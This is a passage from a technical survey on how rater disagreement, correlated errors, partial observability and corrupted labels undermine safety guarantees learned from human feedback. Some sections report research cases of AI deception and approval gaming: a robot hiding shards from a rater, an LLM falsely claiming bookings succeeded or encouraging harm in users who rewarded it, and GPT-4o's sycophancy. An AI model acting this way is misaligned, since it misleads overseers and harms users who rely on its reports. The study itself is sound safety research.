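### How often raters agree

For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided separately whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 requests and answers. They chose the same action 85.5% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about how related cases compare, they agreed about 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.8 on those questions. Two experts who judged the behaviour of phone-operating agents for *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75.

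People can agree much less when they compare responses. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, agreement on harmlessness was 67%. Some disagreement is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that people will disagree about nearly equal responses. Language models used as raters also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples from a public safety dataset.

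If two raters err independently and equally often, 90% agreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time. At that rate, an owner who answers SABRE's 70 questions has a 98% chance of giving at least one wrong label. But measuring agreement doesn't detect errors that both raters make, such as overlooking the same frayed cord.

People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also compared harm ratings for requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The 16.7% comes from only three pairs of requests, so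 other requests might give a quite different figure.

These errors did not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive, but leave open whether filtering them out would produce better reward models. Part of the pattern may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

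### Why more raters don't remove a shared error

Suppose each person mislabels a case 10% of the time, independently of everyone else. A majority vote of three people is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. But asking more people makes the wrong answer more likely when most people make the same mistake. Suppose the vacuuming robot tends to drag a rug to the top of the stairs, and 60% of people wrongly think this is harmless. A vote of three is then wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

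Most errors lie somewhere between these two cases. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The language-model experiment of Chen and colleagues used 256 simulated answers per question. With real people and a correlation of 0.1, those 256 answers would be worth fewer than 10, and so would a million. The error bounds in the proofs shrink with the number of answers because they set $\rho$ to zero.

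### When raters have different standards

Raters can disagree on principle as well as by mistake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their ratings. Only 27% of the variation in the ratings, a share called the *intraclass correlation*, reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The intraclass correlation is also low when the responses are all of similar quality, and three psychiatrists can't represent a profession. But the interviews show that at least some of the disagreement was a matter of principle.

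One scale measured how clearly the chatbot stated its own limits. Rater C gave 92% of the responses 2 points, because Rater C required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional for a high score. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave scores from 3 to 5. If 3 points or more counted as "safe", Rater A would pass almost everything and Rater C would reject at least 92%.

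The theorems assume that all the safety labels reflect a single limit, but these two psychiatrists would set it differently. If six raters in ten share A's standard, a typical response gets about 60% "safe" answers and counts as within the limit, but it counts as over the limit if only four in ten do. Hiring more psychiatrists makes the average more stable, but its value still depends on the proportion of each kind the developer hires. Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may match no expert's judgment.

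According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), comparisons between two responses also don't reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and a learner needs rankings of at least three responses to identify it.

### What a wrong link function does

Suppose people's answers are twice as noisy as the learner assumes. Under the assumed model, a trajectory with score $x$ relative to the limit is called "safe" with probability $\sigma(x)$, but the true probability is $\sigma(x/2)$. A trajectory 2 points inside the limit then gets 73% "safe" answers instead of 88%, so the learner infers a score of 1. It halves all other scores too, and more answers make its estimates more precise without correcting this error.

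Whether this moves the limit depends on what the learner does with the scores:

| Use of the scores | True value | Inferred value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety labels, required margin 0 | margin −1 | margin −0.5 | None: still over the limit |
| Learned cost, limit −4 | cost −6 | cost −3 | Rejects a policy within the limit |
| Learned cost, limit +1 | cost +1.6 | cost +0.8 | Accepts a policy over the limit |
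| Comparison with a run of known cost 2, limit 5 | cost 6 | cost 4 | Accepts a run over the limit |
| Average margin, extra noise only on the harmful run | margin −0.25 | margin +0.125 | Accepts a policy over the limit |

Halving every score leaves the sign of an average unchanged, so a limit at zero stays in place. Chen and colleagues' barrier would be calculated from half the real margin, which would double its penalty, so the policy would earn less reward but remain within the limit. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit on learned cost at zero in most of their experiments, where halving would do no harm. Where they set it at −4, the limit on true cost would in effect be −8.

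In the fourth row, the learner has the cost of one run and uses comparisons to estimate how much worse another one is. It estimates a difference of 2, but the true difference is 4. If the limit is set 3 points above the known run, the robot can therefore go up to 6 points above it, causing twice as much extra harm as the designer intended.

The last row is probably the most realistic case. Two equally likely runs have margins of +1 and −1.5, so the policy breaks the limit on average. If people's answers are twice as noisy for the harmful run only, the learner infers margins of +1 and −0.75 and wrongly concludes that the policy is safe. In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more about responses to suicidal users than about responses concerning ADHD, with mean deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. A difference in this direction could make a learner underestimate harm.

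Differences in raters' standards can cause this extra noise. Even if each rater answers consistently, raters with different thresholds switch from "safe" to "unsafe" at different scores, so the pooled curve is flatter than any individual rater's.

Some newer methods don't require a known link function. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) offers a provable method for reinforcement learning from comparisons with an unknown link, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops the logistic curve from DPO-style training. With safety labels, a learner that only had to decide which side of the limit each trajectory is on would just need to know that the curve passes through one half at the limit. To enforce a limit on average harm, the learner must also estimate how far each trajectory is from the limit, and those estimates depend on the shape of the curve.

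### What the rater cannot see

Suppose the vacuuming robot has knocked over a vase. It can leave the shards in the hall, an outcome worth −5 to the owner, or push them under the sofa, where somebody may later cut a hand, an outcome worth −6. A hall where nothing broke is worth +1. The owner can't see under the sofa. When she finds a tidy hall, she thinks it 90% likely that nothing broke, so she values what she sees at

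$$0.9\times 1 + 0.1\times(-6) = 0.3.$$

Training on her answers therefore gives the robot 0.3 for hiding the shards and −5 for leaving them in view. Safety labels have the same weakness. If the limit were at zero, she would call the run with the hidden shards "safe" more often than not.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that this is a general problem. They assume that a rater sees only observations $\vec o$ of a run $\vec s$, forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and answers according to the return she expects under that belief. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns not the true return $G$ but

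$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec o)}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big],$$

which measures how good the run looks. Take a policy that is best by this measure but not by the true one, and compare it with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best. Their Theorem 4.5 states that the first policy must do at least one of two things:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it makes the rater overestimate its runs by more on average, and so looks better.
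- *Overjustification*: it makes the rater underestimate its runs by less on average, but at a cost in true return.

The robot with the vase is an example of deceptive inflation. An agent that prints a long, unwanted log to prove it installed a program is an example of overjustification. The result also applies to DPO.

Lang and colleagues show that a learner may be unable to recover the true return from a rater with a limited view, even if it knows her beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. In the example, if an undamaged hall were worth 0 instead of 1 and hidden shards were worth +3 instead of −6, the tidy hall would still be worth 0.3 to the owner, and she would give exactly the same answers. But a robot trained on the new values would break a vase to hide the shards.

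Lang and colleagues prove that in cases without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. They also ran four small tests with a simulated rater. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them. A learner that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

Later work develops this approach. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating each answer as feedback on the behaviour the person believes took place, and describes such beliefs by the strength of a set of features. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that must infer the states behind the compared runs with an imperfect model of the world. It proves a bound on the error in the learned reward.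 One term of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another depends on the model's accuracy, so more comparisons alone can't remove it.

### Training for approval

An agent can also exploit the way people answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket but hit an error the user couldn't see, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that.

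When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A limit on average harm might still be met in this case, because the many harmless responses can offset the few harmful ones. If the users supply the safety labels, the harmful responses may be labelled safe.

Countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxicity. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then started talking users out of booking at all. Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in this study and concede that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. The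 experiments show that ordinary training can find such users if they exist.

A related problem occurred in GPT-4o after OpenAI updated it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

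The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users liked the new model, and most automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

Neither system had a safety proof, so neither case contradicts a theorem. But under a proof that measured safety by people's approval, the flattery would have counted as safe, along with everything else people liked.

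### Proofs that allow for wrong answers

Another line of work assumes only that the number of wrong answers is limited, without modeling why they are wrong. An answer counts as *corrupted* if somebody altered it after the assumed model produced it, so ordinary disagreement over close calls doesn't count toward the limit.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary flip up to $C$ answers over $K$ episodes. After each episode, a person compares the run with a fixed reference run. A flipped answer does the most damage when the run has features the learner knows little about. Their method therefore gives such comparisons less weight, and it fixes the weight before seeing the answer. The aim is the best average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the total shortfall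 is at most

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

where $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the link function. The first term is the cost of learning from honest answers, and the second is the cost of the flipped ones. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), an added penalty in proportion to $C$ is also the standard benchmark for simpler problems, in which the learner makes separate decisions.

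The average shortfall per episode falls towards zero if the number of flipped answers stays fixed, but not if a constant share of the answers is corrupted. With 10 features, scores between −1 and 1, and a focus on the worst 5% of runs, the second term of the bound adds 1,000 times the corrupted share to the average shortfall. At one flipped answer in 500, this reaches 2, the largest shortfall possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the plain average over all runs, this happens at one in 25, so focusing on the worst 5% makes the guarantee 20 times as sensitive to false answers.

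Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study several agents that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. An attacker may alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the records in any way, including the trajectories. They bound how much the agents could still gain, in total, if each changed its policy while the others kept theirs. The bound grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$ if the unaltered data cover every direction of the feature space. With weaker coverage it grows like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and they report the same rate for earlier work with a single agent. Without the constants, the two rates compare as follows:

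| Corrupted share | Full coverage | Weaker coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 |

With weaker coverage, reducing the error from corruption to a tenth requires a hundredth as many corrupted records. More data shrinks a different term in the bound and does not reduce this error.

The designer also has to know an upper limit on corruption in advance. Ni and Lai give their learner an upper bound on $C$, and *RoDiF* (2026), a method for fine-tuning robot policies, needs an estimated upper bound on the share of wrong labels. Agreement between raters can't establish this bound, because raters who make the same mistake still agree.

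Ni and Lai's theorem and Nika and colleagues' theorem bound lost performance but include no safety limit. When a safety limit applies to an average, we can calculate the effect of corruption directly. In Chen and colleagues' language-model experiment, harmlessness scores ranged from 0 to 5, and training settled at an average about 0.17 above the required minimum. If human raters had given 3.5% of the responses the top score when they deserved the bottom one, the measured average would have been 0.175 too high, enough to hide a violation. A designer who trusts an upper bound on such errors can raise the required minimum by the corresponding amount.

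*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) keeps two kinds of feedback apart. It uses comparisons to score the recorded runs for training, and separate safety labels, which training never uses, to decide whether the result gets a certificate. In its tests, flipped comparisons made the scoring worse but never invalidated the certificate. The method is strict, since only 11% of its runs earned a certificate.
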